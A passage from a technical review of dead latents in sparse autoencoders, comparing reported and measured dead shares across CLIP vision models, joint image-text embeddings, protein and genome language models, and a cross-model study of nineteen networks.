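The results fit that reasoning. The table shows the percentage of latents that were dead during training. The team weighted the errors at different values of k either equally or more heavily at small k.

| CLIP model | Width | TopK, k = 64 | TopK, k = 128 | TopK, k = 256 | Matryoshka, more weight at small k | Matryoshka, equal weight |
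|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 6,144 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12,288 | 16.9 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24,576 | 38.0 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4,096 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8,192 | 15.5 | 7.3 | 57.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16,384 | 34.4 | 20.3 | 64.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The ReLU autoencoders had no dead latents in training at any width, though most of them were also much less sparse. With TopK, the dead share rose with width in every series. (For the 38.0%, another table in the paper lists 2,079 dead latents instead of 9,347, probably a copying error, since 2,079 is the count for the autoencoder half as wide.) Zaigrajew and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of the latents in their Matryoshka autoencoders are dead, which is true of most of them but not of the two equal-weight ones at the middle widths.

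Raising k from 64 to 128 lowers the dead share in all six rows of the table, but raising it further to 256 increases the share in five of them. On ViT-B/16 with 8,192 latents, this second increase in k takes the dead share from 7.3% to 57.2%. Zaigrajew and colleagues tuned the training settings on the narrowest ViT-L/14 autoencoders, starting from values found on another CLIP model, then reused the tuned settings for the wider autoencoders and for ViT-B/16. These settings may work poorly for some combinations of k and width. The table also does not show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

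Zaigrajew and colleagues also counted dead latents on ImageNet after training, and for TopK these counts differed greatly from those recorded during training. On ViT-L/14 with 6,144 latents and k = 64, 335 latents were dead in training and none on ImageNet. On ViT-B/16 with 16,384 latents and k = 256, 10,480 were dead in training and 1 on ImageNet.

The sparsity figures for the same test suggest why. In the first of these autoencoders, 95.0% of latents were zero on the average ImageNet image, which leaves about 307 active. TopK with k = 64 would have allowed only 64, so the test must have run with ReLU alone. The latents that became active again had been dead because TopK zeroed them, not because ReLU did. The images also changed from CC3M to ImageNet, but that alone is unlikely to have reactivated over 10,000 latents. The training counts are the relevant ones for anyone who uses these autoencoders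 with TopK.

Zaigrajew and colleagues made a small change to the Matryoshka design, limiting each latent's value with a smooth function that levels off. At 12,288 latents, this further reduced the number dead in training, from 491 to 172 with equal weights and from 124 to 66 with more weight at small k. On ImageNet, however, the number of dead latents in the equal-weight version rose from 22 to 87.

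Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, covered the widest range of sizes. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 20 on CLS tokens from four layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 and on its final embedding. They used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 latents per dimension, which gives 1,024 to 65,536 latents for the layers. They also trained a Matryoshka version of each autoencoder. Unlike the version used by Zaigrajew and colleagues, it nests parts of the dictionary, so that the first sixteenth of the latents has to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes it, and so on up to all of them.

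They aimed to score how consistent the images that activate each latent are, and they do not report the share of dead latents at each width. However, in a Matryoshka autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the final embedding, only 10 latents had fewer than 16 activating images in the training set, so at most 10 (0.08%) were dead on those images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of the same width at nearly the same place in CLIP, with a larger k, and 7% to 17% of the latents were dead. Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 updates of 4,096 vectors, or about 320 passes through ImageNet, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues made 30 passes through CC3M, equivalent to roughly 22,000 updates of that size. The sparsity rule, the nesting, the images and the learning rate also differed. The comparison rules out the idea that CLIP's final embedding has too little variety for 12,288 latents,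 but it does not show which of these differences kept the latents alive.

### Dead latents in the shared image-text space

The studies above trained autoencoders on images, except for one comparison in which Zaigrajew and colleagues used captions. Wen, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Matryoshka*, 2025) trained a single autoencoder on both images and captions, and dead latents remained a problem despite several measures against them.

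Their purpose was faster search. Comparing long embeddings across a large database is slow, so they replace each embedding with the latents of a TopK autoencoder, of which only k are nonzero. They call the method contrastive sparse representation. Its loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}.$$

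The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors with k and with 4k active latents. The larger number lets latents that narrowly miss the top k receive a gradient. The third is AuxK, with the weight that Gao and colleagues used in most runs. The last is a contrastive loss. For a batch of B inputs with latent vectors z_i, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j)}.$$

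This loss is low when the latent vectors of different inputs have small dot products. Because latents are never negative, the dot product of two latent vectors is zero only if they share no active latent. The loss therefore rewards the autoencoder for spreading its inputs over more of the dictionary.

Wen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on embeddings from ResNet-50, an image classifier. A plain TopK autoencoder had many dead latents. Adding AuxK and the 4k term reduced the number, and adding the contrastive loss reduced it further, most clearly at k = 8, 16 and 32.

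The image-text experiments used a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings, and one encoder and decoder for both images and text. The autoencoders had 2,048 latents for MS COCO and Flickr30K, two sets of captioned photographs, and 4,096 for CC3M. AuxK could train up to 512 or 1,024 dead latents at a time, or a quarter to a half of the dictionary.

The test measured how often the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, appeared among the top five results. On MS COCO, full embeddings scored 74.4% for image-to-caption retrieval. The new method scored 71.4% with 256 active latents, 69.3% with 128 and 62.8% with 64. A sparse autoencoder without the contrastive loss fell to 56.3%. The new method was 4 to 5 points ahead of its main competing method at 256 and 128 latents, and 0.1 points ahead at 64. The competing method retrains the whole image model so that shortened embeddings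 still work.

Wen and colleagues found that the drop coincided with a sharp rise in dead latents, which they plot without giving percentages. The same method had worked at similar sparsity on images and text separately, so they suspect that the shared space needs its own design. They leave the problem open.

Their comparison partly supports their claim. ImageNet accuracy only fell from 71.3% with 256 active latents to 70.9% with 64, and it was still 67.8% with 8. But sorting photographs into 1,000 classes takes less detail than picking out one caption among thousands. Some of the loss at k = 64 would probably have occurred even with every latent alive, because 64 numbers hold less information than 256. Nobody has separated the effect of having fewer active latents from the effect of dead latents, for example by reviving the dead latents at k = 64 and remeasuring the score.

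The runs may also have been too short for AuxK to do much. Five passes through MS COCO or Flickr30K, or one through CC3M, supply fewer than 10 million vectors, even if images and captions both count. With the usual window of 10 million, AuxK would never have switched on, so its failure here is evidence against it only if the window was much shorter.

Another possible cause is the layout of CLIP's embedding space. Image and caption embeddings form two separate clusters, even though matching pairs are closer than mismatched ones. A shared autoencoder subtracts a single bias b, which cannot equal both clusters' averages. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoided this by subtracting each modality's own average (images or text) before encoding. Doing the same in the experiments of Wen and colleagues would be a simple way to test this explanation.

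### Latents that respond to only one modality

When an autoencoder is trained on two modalities, the percentage of its latents counted as dead depends on which modalities the test set contains. Suppose an autoencoder trained on images and captions has 10,000 latents, of which 5,000 fire only on images, 3,500 only on captions, 1,000 on both and 500 on neither. The percentage of dead latents would be 40% on a test set of images, 55% on a test set of captions and 5% on a test set with both.

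| Test set | Latents that never fire | Dead share |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 3,500 + 500 | 40% |
| Captions only | 5,000 + 500 | 55% |
| Both | 500 | 5% |

Only the 500 latents are dead for the purposes of training. A latent is dead on the joint set only if it is dead on both parts, so the joint count cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate counts. The gap between the single-modality counts and the joint count grows as more latents fire on only one modality.

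Zaigrajew and colleagues report dead latents on both images and captions. Their widest equal-weight Matryoshka autoencoder on ViT-L/14, with 24,576 latents, had 297 dead latents on ImageNet and 126 on the captions of the CC3M validation set. At most 126 latents can be dead on both, so at least 171 of the latents that no ImageNet photograph activates do fire on some caption. They may fire because the captions mention things that ImageNet photographs rarely show, even though the autoencoder trained only on images and the caption set is far smaller. Since the images and captions come from different datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of modality from the effect of the choice of data.

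A latent can also fire on a modality without helping much to reconstruct it. The TopK autoencoder with 6,144 latents and k = 64 had no dead latents on either ImageNet or the captions in these tests, but it left 76% of the variance unexplained on captions, compared with 17% on images.

For an autoencoder meant to serve both modalities, the share of dead latents is most informative when reported for images, for text and for both together. The combined set needs enough inputs of each kind, since a sample of 100,000 inputs with 1% captions contains only 1,000 captions and will miss most rare text latents. During training, if long stretches of the data contain only images, a revival method with a short window may misclassify text latents as dead and overwrite them.

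Language models with image input raise the same issue within a single sequence. LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 vectors, while a short question about it takes perhaps 20 tokens. An autoencoder trained on the language model's activations for such sequences would get mostly image positions, and every image-specific latent would count as dead in a long text-only test.

Pach and colleagues placed an autoencoder between the CLIP image encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5. It had 65,536 latents, and they trained it on two random patch vectors from each ImageNet photograph. When they raised the value of a single latent that responded to pencils, LLaVA wrote about pencils in response to a prompt for a love poem. The experiment shows that latents learned from images can influence the text that follows. None of the studies in this section measured dead latents inside the language model, since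 they all trained their autoencoders on image encoders or on finished embeddings.

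## Dead latents reported in protein and genome models

Few papers on protein autoencoders report how many latents are dead. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reports that 0.1% to 5% of latents were dead, depending on the layer, in three layers of a small protein model. Several other groups trained with a loss term meant to keep latents alive but did not publish the share that still died.

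### Residues, families and rare latents

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with one letter for each of about 20 kinds of amino acid. A protein language model takes this string as input, with one token per residue (an amino acid in the chain). Meta trained ESM-2, the subject model in most of this work, to predict hidden residues, about 15% of each sequence, from the residues on both sides. Each layer computes one activation vector per residue, with 320 numbers in the smallest version (8 million parameters) and 2,560 in the 3-billion-parameter version.

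A text model has tens of thousands of tokens, so a latent may fire rarely just because it responds to an unusual word. Proteins have a much smaller alphabet, and almost any sample of them contains all the common amino acids many times over. A rare protein latent therefore usually depends on context, such as a short pattern of residues that occurs in one family of related proteins. ESM-2 appears to store many such patterns. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) traces the model's structure predictions to the statistics of motifs that evolve together.

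Proteins in the same family share much of their sequence, so a latent for that family fires in all of them and may not fire anywhere else. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, describe a latent that fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Their test set of 25,000 proteins has 45 of these enzymes, so the latent fires about 90 times. If the average protein has 300 residues, that is about once in 83,000 residues. A sample of 100,000 residues contains only about 330 whole proteins, and 55% of such samples would contain no tyrosine recombinase. If the firings were independent, only 30% of samples of that size would contain none.

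The choice of test proteins also matters. To see which latents fire on which proteins, Setlur and colleagues grouped the sequences in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, by similarity and took at most one protein from each group. This covers more families with the same number of proteins, but a latent specific to one group of near-identical proteins can then fire on only one protein.

### Measured counts for the smallest ESM-2

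Setlur and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on layers 2, 4 and 6 of the six-layer, 8-million-parameter ESM-2. The autoencoders they selected each have 10,240 latents. They counted dead latents over windows of 100 and 1,000 training steps. The number of residues in a window differs between layers because the batch sizes differ.

| Layer | L0 | Dead over 100 steps | Dead over 1,000 steps | Residues in 1,000 steps |
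|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 335 | 580 (5.7%) | 533 (5.2%) | 4.1 million |
| 4 | 252 | 51 (0.5%) | 9 (0.09%) | 2.0 million |
| 6 | 727 | 160 (1.6%) | 155 (1.5%) | 1.0 million |

At layers 2 and 6, a window ten times as long hardly changes the number of silent latents, so most of them had probably stopped firing altogether. At layer 4, 42 of the 51 latents that were silent over the short window fired during the longer one, so they fire rarely but aren't dead. Layer 2 has the most dead latents even though its window covers the most residues, so the difference in windows can't explain its higher count.

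These autoencoders had little protection against dead latents beyond a warm-up that gradually raised the L1 penalty to full strength. Setlur and colleagues describe no resampling or auxiliary loss, and unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

A likely reason for the low counts of dead latents is that many latents fire on each residue. At layers 2 and 6, L0 is higher than the 320 dimensions of the activation vector. Any 320-dimensional vector can be written exactly as a combination of 320 independent directions, so these autoencoders use more latents per residue than a perfect reconstruction would need. The average latent fires on 2.5% to 7.1% of residues, depending on the layer, compared with 0.8% in a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 latents and k = 64, the standard choice of Simon and colleagues.

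Layer 4 has the lowest L0 of the three layers and also the fewest dead latents, the reverse of what the Llama-3.1-8B measurements would suggest, so L0 does not explain the differences between the layers. Layer 4's autoencoder also had the lowest learning rate, and the penalty differed, so the counts do not show whether the layer itself matters.

The way Setlur and colleagues chose these autoencoders may also have lowered the counts of dead latents. They searched over learning rates, penalties, widths and batch sizes, completing 11 runs for layer 2, 33 for layer 4 and about 30 for layer 6. For each layer, they kept the run that best preserved ESM-2's predictions among those that had not "collapsed". A run in which most latents died would probably count as collapsed. Of these studies, this one came closest to choosing runs for their low dead share, so the range of 0.1% to 5% describes the selected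 runs, not a typical run. Layer 2, which had the fewest runs to choose from, had the highest dead share.

The same autoencoders would appear to have many more dead latents if they were tested only on metagenomic proteins, which come from DNA collected in environments such as soil and seawater. Setlur and colleagues also ran them on 50,000 families of these proteins, and 36% of latents at layer 2, 22% at layer 4 and 9% at layer 6 did not activate on any family. At layer 4, that is about 2,275 latents, compared with 9 that did not activate over the longer training window. Some of the gap may depend on how strongly a latent had to respond to count as active.

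### Studies that give no percentage

Simon and Zou, who wrote the 2026 study of activation outliers with a third author, used the same subject model, width and sparsity rule two years earlier. They trained 20 autoencoders for each of the six layers, on 5 million proteins from UniRef50, a large collection of protein sequences. The L1 penalty again rose gradually, starting from zero. The preprint gives no count of dead latents and describes no method for reviving them. *Nature Methods* published a version of the study in 2025.

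Simon and Zou chose one autoencoder per layer by how well its best latents matched known biological concepts. This probably gives an indirect advantage to runs with more live latents, because more live latents mean more chances to match a concept. Some later analyses also left out latents that fired strongly on too few proteins. The analysis of protein structure, for example, required at least 25 suitable proteins per latent. This filter excludes dead latents, but they are not counted separately.

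Simon and Zou could have counted dead latents with little extra work. To put all latents on the same scale, they recorded the highest value each one reached on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. Any latent whose highest value is zero is dead on that set.

Although Setlur and colleagues borrowed much of the code, their counts are a poor substitute. Their learning rates were more than 500 times the 10⁻⁷ used for the chosen *InterPLM* autoencoders. They also trained on only 50,000 proteins, going through them 43 to 170 times, while the *InterPLM* runs probably used most of their proteins no more than once.

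In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (ICML 2025) trained TopK autoencoders on activations from the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, using a million UniRef50 sequences. Most of the autoencoders have 4,096 latents with k = 64. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, with no auxiliary term.

The preprint sorts latents by firing pattern and defines dead latents as those that no test sequence activates. Latents that fewer than five sequences activate go in a separate category, "not enough data". This distinction is useful for proteins because a latent for a small protein family could easily fall in the second category. The preprint plots how the latents divide among the categories at different layers, but its text gives no percentage for dead latents.

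Many of the latents that Adams and colleagues describe are specific to one protein family but also fire weakly on most other proteins. Such a latent is alive on almost any sample if every activation above zero counts as firing, but with a higher threshold it would look dead on any sample that lacks its family.

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained TopK, L1 and Matryoshka autoencoders on layers 18 and 36 of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which supplies the input to the structure predictor ESMFold. They used 2.5 billion residues and mostly 20,480 latents. The Matryoshka autoencoders used BatchTopK and an auxiliary loss, taken from Gao and colleagues and a public code library, "to reduce dead latents". The paper does not report how many dead latents remained.

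Without a figure for dead latents, one of their comparisons is harder to interpret. They trained autoencoders with 20,480 latents and k = 100 on both the 8-million and the 3-billion-parameter models and found that the larger model's latents matched far more biological concepts. But the small model's autoencoder had 64 latents per dimension, while the large model's had only 8. If many more latents were dead in the small model's autoencoder, part of the gap would be due to how well the autoencoder trained rather than what the subject model had learned. ESMFold's predicted structures were almost as accurate with the autoencoder's output as with the original layer 36 activations, but this doesn't rule out many dead latents, because an autoencoder can reconstruct well despite them.

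### Training on a single protein family

Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, trained on much narrower data. They wanted to predict how mutations affect a protein when only a few laboratory measurements are available. For each of six sets of measurements, they fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on relatives of the protein, then trained a separate TopK autoencoder on layer 24 with 4,096 latents and k = 128. They used AuxK with a weight of 1/32 and up to 256 latents at a time, but do not report the share of dead latents with these settings.

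The smallest training set had 396 relatives of green fluorescent protein, and the training schedule repeated it 1,000 times. The protein has 238 residues, so the set comes to roughly 94,000 residue positions. A window of 10 million residues would cover the set more than 100 times. With a set this small, researchers could identify exactly which latents are dead on the training data by running the autoencoder once on every sequence.

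Dead latents could also affect the evidence for one of the paper's explanations, that the autoencoder concentrates biological information in a few latents. Tsui and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the latents and found that the largest 5% of its weights accounted for 37% to 38% of the variance, compared with 27% to 28% when they used ESM-2's activations directly. Ridge regression gives a weight of zero to any input that is always zero, including every dead latent, so dead latents make the weights look more concentrated without any change in the live ones. Repeating the calculation with only live latents would remove this effect.

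*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies the *InterPLM* design, again with 10,240 latents, to 100,000 sequences of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments with a common overall shape. This is more sequences than were used for green fluorescent protein, but they still cover only one kind of protein. The share of dead latents measured on varied UniRef50 proteins would not necessarily apply to this model, even with the same autoencoder design.

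### ESMC-6B and Evo 2

In January 2026, EvolutionaryScale and Biohub released ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters, together with an autoencoder for its layer 60. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this autoencoder to predict what enzymes do. They describe it as a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and k = 64, but do not report what share of its latents are dead or which safeguards the developers used against dead latents.

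The developers report that GPT-5 wrote a biological description for each of the 16,384 latents. Such descriptions are normally based on the proteins that activate a latent, and a dead latent has none. The number of latents is also a power of two, a common choice of width, which suggests that the developers did not delete dead latents before the release. Both facts suggest that few latents are dead, but neither is a measurement, because a language model can write a plausible description from very weak evidence. A direct count should be possible, since the developers have published the latents' values for 6.8 billion proteins, but in a set that large even a latent that fires once in a billion residues would count as alive.

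Genome models work in a similar way, but their input is DNA, which has only four letters. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, uses an autoencoder trained on the genome model Evo 2. Latent 19,746 responds to this viral DNA. It fired cleanly in the right regions of some genomes, but in others it fired noisily or only in a few places unrelated to viruses. The benchmark results do not include what share of the autoencoder's latents were dead.

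The example shows why the choice of genomes would affect a count of dead latents. A bacterial genome often has several million letters, so with one token per letter, a window of 10 million tokens might cover only two or three genomes. A latent for a gene that those bacteria lack would appear dead, even if the gene is common in other genomes.

### Proteins as a domain

The protein studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the dead share.

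| Study | Subject model | Layers | Width | Sparsity rule | Stated safeguard | Dead share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million | 1 to 6 | 10,240 | ReLU with L1 | gradual rise of the penalty | none in the preprint |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million | 2, 4, 6 | 10,240 | ReLU with L1 | gradual rise of the penalty | 5.2%, 0.09%, 1.5% |
| Adams and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million | several | mostly 4,096 | TopK, mostly k = 64 | none | no percentage in the text |
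| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 billion | 18, 36 | mostly 20,480 | TopK, L1, Matryoshka | auxiliary loss | none |
| Tsui and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million, fine-tuned | 24 | 4,096 | TopK, k = 128 | AuxK | none |
| Hu and colleagues, on a released autoencoder | ESMC, 6 billion | 60 | 16,384 | TopK, k = 64 | none mentioned | none |

The groups also scaled the activations differently. Parsan and colleagues rescaled them to an average length of 1. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes an autoencoder with 40,960 latents for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and reports better results with raw activations than with normalized ones.

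Protein activations do not always leave most latents dead. Setlur and colleagues' counts show that nearly all of 10,240 latents stayed alive for at least one protein model, in an autoencoder with many latents active per input. Simon and colleagues used a single TopK recipe with far fewer active latents per input, and found that for many protein models most latents were dead even with the best of the learning rates they tried. The two results are compatible because the sparsity rule, L0 and most of the subject models differ.

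The missing percentages are not evidence that dead latents were either rare or common. Researchers may leave out the share of dead latents because it was low and seemed unimportant, because it was embarrassingly high, or because they never measured it. Using an auxiliary loss does not show that a group had a problem with dead latents either, since the loss is a standard part of the recipe of Gao and colleagues.

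All six studies in the table used models from the ESM family, and five used ESM-2. Protein models with other designs could behave differently. The common recipe of Simon and colleagues extends to several of these, including ProGen2 and AlphaFold 3.

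## One training recipe compared across model families

The shares of dead latents in separate reports come from autoencoders that differ in width, sparsity, training time, protection against dead latents and subject model. In work presented at ICML 2026, Simon and colleagues removed most of these differences by applying one kind of autoencoder, with the same settings, to models of language, images, proteins and DNA.

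### Nineteen models and 454 layers

Most of their measurements come from untrained autoencoders. They recorded activations for 10 million tokens (or patches, or residues) from each of 19 subject models. For each layer, they set up a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 latents, k = 64, random encoder directions and zero biases, and counted the latents that never ranked among the top 64 on any of 100,000 held-out inputs. They excluded each model's embedding layer, which left 454 combinations of model and layer: 87 from language models, 121 from vision models, 215 from protein models and 31 from a genome model.

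Learning rates, training time and auxiliary losses cannot affect the share of dead latents in an untrained autoencoder. The width and k are also constant, so apart from chance differences in the random directions, any difference in that share must come from the activations.

Simon and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 14 of the models: three language models, four vision models, six protein models and one genome model. They usually used one layer per model and describe the chosen layers as representative middle layers, although the one for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, is the last of the 37 they measured. They tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. A standard run had 100,000 updates of 4,096 vectors each, or about 40 passes through the recorded activations. The comparison across all 14 models used runs ten times as long.

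The share of dead latents varied widely with the learning rate, so choosing runs by reconstruction error could have affected the results. A run with slightly worse reconstruction might have had far fewer dead latents.

### Dead latents before training

The table gives the share of latents that were dead at initialization for 11 of the 19 models, each at the layer Simon and colleagues list as its worst.

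| Subject model | Kind of model | Layer | Dead at initialization | Live latents, of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | language | 2 | 3.6% | 7,897 |
| GPT-2 | language | 11 | 32.7% | 5,513 |
| ModernBERT | language, fills in hidden words | 5 | 67.5% | 2,662 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | image generator | 4 | 61.4% | 3,162 |
| DINOv3-7B | image encoder trained without captions | 1 | 74.6% | 2,081 |
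| gLM2 | proteins and DNA | 27 | 49.0% | 4,178 |
| ProGen2-large | protein generator | 1 | 51.0% | 4,014 |
| ESM2-650M | proteins | 1 | 91.6% | 688 |
| ESM3 | proteins, successor to ESM-2 | 1 | 98.9% | 90 |
| AlphaFold 3 | structures of proteins and other molecules | only one measured | 99.0% | 82 |
| Evo 1 | genomes, predecessor of Evo 2 | 14 | 95.9% | 336 |

TopK selects 64 latents for every input, so at least 64 must be alive and the share of dead latents can't exceed 99.2%. The autoencoders trained on ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 are almost at that limit. Across 100,000 inputs, TopK selects nearly the same few latents every time.

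Simon and colleagues defined the "worst" layer as the one with the most dead latents after mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation from every input, but the table shows the share before mean-centring. Some models have a higher share at another layer, such as DINOv3-7B, with 87.6% at layer 4. The paper labels all these latents dead by TopK, but the count includes those that are dead by ReLU. In Evo 1, about 17% of the latents are dead by ReLU and another 79% are dead by TopK alone.

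Protein models tend to start with more dead latents than language models, but the two groups overlap. ModernBERT starts with a higher share of dead latents than gLM2, both sizes of ProGen2, Stable Diffusion and the two DINOv2 image encoders (about 55% each). ModernBERT and Pythia-70M processed the same web text, so the input data cannot explain the 64-percentage-point difference between them.

Model size has no consistent effect on the share of dead latents. At layer 1 of ESM-2, the share rises from 82.0% in the 35-million-parameter model to 91.6% at 650 million parameters and 98.1% at 3 billion. At layer 1 of ProGen2, the share is lower in the larger model, at 51.0% compared with 59.5% in the smaller one.

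### Dead latents after training

Training could eliminate dead latents for every language model, but on many of the protein and vision models even the best run left most latents dead. The share of dead latents ranges from under 5% to over 95% across the trained models. In a summary for general readers, Simon and colleagues say that 50% to 95% of latents go unused for many networks, "especially in biology and vision".

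AuxK helped with some models but did not bring the share of dead latents below 75% in the worst cases. At layer 24, in the middle of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without AuxK and about 25% with it.

AlphaFold 3 appears in the paper with three different dead shares:

- The 72% comes from a trained autoencoder. Simon and colleagues contrast it with a share near zero for GPT-2 under the same settings, "same auxiliary losses" included.
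- The 98% is the share at initialization, without auxiliary losses. It is also the share that remained after training in a separate comparison with layer 9 of ESM3, which started at about 98% too but fell to 83%.
- The 99.0% in the table above is another measurement at initialization.

AuxK is the most likely reason for the difference between 72% and 98% after training, but the runs may also have differed in length. The 72% is slightly below the 75% given for the worst cases with AuxK, so AlphaFold 3 may not be among them. The AlphaFold 3 figures all come from one place in the network, so the paper's most striking contrast comes from only one of its 454 data points.

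### Large differences within one model

Simon and colleagues report that, with the same autoencoder and settings, more than 80% of latents are dead in ESM3's early layers and fewer than 20% in its later ones. This variation within one protein model is the best evidence against attributing these results simply to a difference between protein and language models.

The share of dead latents differs by over 60 percentage points between layers of ESM3, about as much as it differs between many domains. These layers belong to the same network and processed the same proteins, yet the later ones don't have many dead latents, so the cause must be something that changes from layer to layer. Simon and colleagues attribute most of the difference to γ, the size of the average activation relative to the variation between inputs.

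The paper gives the ESM3 range alongside its results for trained autoencoders, but its sweep over all the layers used untrained ones, so it's unclear whether the range describes autoencoders before or after training. The argument works in either case.

The share of dead latents at initialization also varies by layer in other models. DINOv3-B, a smaller image encoder, has 86.4% dead latents at layer 1 and 57.6% at layer 3. ModernBERT-Large has 34.5% at layer 20 and 51.3% at layer 25. Differences between layers were equally large in trained autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

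The domain may still matter indirectly, because protein models might produce layers with a large average activation more often than language models do. Simon and colleagues do not explain why that would be. But someone about to train an autoencoder on a protein model would learn more from measuring the layer they plan to use than from an average over protein models.

### Small language models and one set of images

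The three language models tested, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, could all reach zero dead latents, but each was tested at only one layer. All three have fewer than half a billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. By comparison, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents autoencoders with widths of about 32,000 to 128,000 for seven Alibaba language models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

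Autoencoders trained on a more recent language model can have many dead latents even with several safeguards. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Qwen3-8B with k = 80, AuxK and a bias that started at the geometric median of the activations, an average that extreme values barely affect. At layer 18, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of training, none were dead. At layer 27, after 50 million tokens, 77.4% were dead, and tripling the width raised this to 89.4%. The layer 27 runs were much shorter. They also used a fixed learning rate, and a sweep like that of Simon and colleagues might have found a better one. Still, I would not expect an autoencoder trained on a newer language model to have few dead latents just because the model processes text.

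Larger language models may also have activations unlike any in the study's sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction holds 99.9% of the variance halfway through Qwen-2.5-7B. The figure for GPT-2 is 97%, and Simon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with no dead latents at the same depth of that model, so one dominant direction is not enough to cause dead latents. But the source of the direction can differ between models. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan were studying whether latents recur between training runs, so their results do not establish what this difference means for dead latents.

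Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, also differ. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, reports 5.5% dead latents for BGE and 29.4% for Google's Gemini embeddings, both with k = 64. The Gemini autoencoder was three times as wide, which may explain part of the gap. Adding an auxiliary loss for dead latents cut the Gemini autoencoder's share to 0.4%, so the high figure was not inherent to the Gemini embeddings.

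Some of the difference between the vision and language results could come from the choice of data. Simon and colleagues ran all five vision models on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images, each only 32 by 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The language models processed a broad sample of web pages. Less varied inputs leave less variation around the average activation, which could raise the share of dead latents if the study's explanation of their cause is right. Repeating the vision measurements on ImageNet would test this.

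The genome results depend on Evo 1 alone, which is unusual even within the study because many of its latents stay dead after mean-centring.

A width of 8,192 is also small by current standards, and the number of latents it gives per dimension varies across models. AlphaFold 3, with 384 dimensions at the measured layer, has 21 latents per dimension. GPT-2 has about 11, and DINOv3-7B and Evo 1 have only 2. These differences cannot explain the overall pattern, since DINOv3-7B and Evo 1 start with high dead shares despite having the fewest latents per dimension. But because the dead share often rises with width, the study's dead shares after training may be too low for the much wider autoencoders that others use.

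The sample includes neither CLIP nor any language model that accepts images, so the study provides no direct evidence about vision-language models. Simon and colleagues used CLIP only to judge how similar the images that activate a latent are. Evidence on vision-language models comes from studies that used other training recipes. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard TopK autoencoders on CLIP embeddings have many dead latents, and that its group-sparse versions have fewer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks dead latents in transcoders for every layer of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a language model that accepts images. It suggests that the lower layers may carry condensed information from the image encoder, or may need a much wider dictionary. Counting dead latents in untrained autoencoders would allow these models to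 be compared with the other 19, and it requires only a sample of their activations.

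## How a large average activation leaves latents dead at initialization

In the layers with the most dead latents, Simon and colleagues found dimensions of the activation vector that are large on every input and hardly vary. Most of the latents are already dead before the first update, when the encoder directions are random and the biases are zero. The researchers' first hypothesis, that these outlier dimensions distort the gradients and gradually damage the autoencoder during training, therefore can't explain most of the deaths. At initialization, the number of dead latents depends mainly on how large the average activation is compared with the variation around it.

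### A constant shift and a varying signal

Let μ be the average activation at a layer. With the biases at zero, a latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation, which has two parts:

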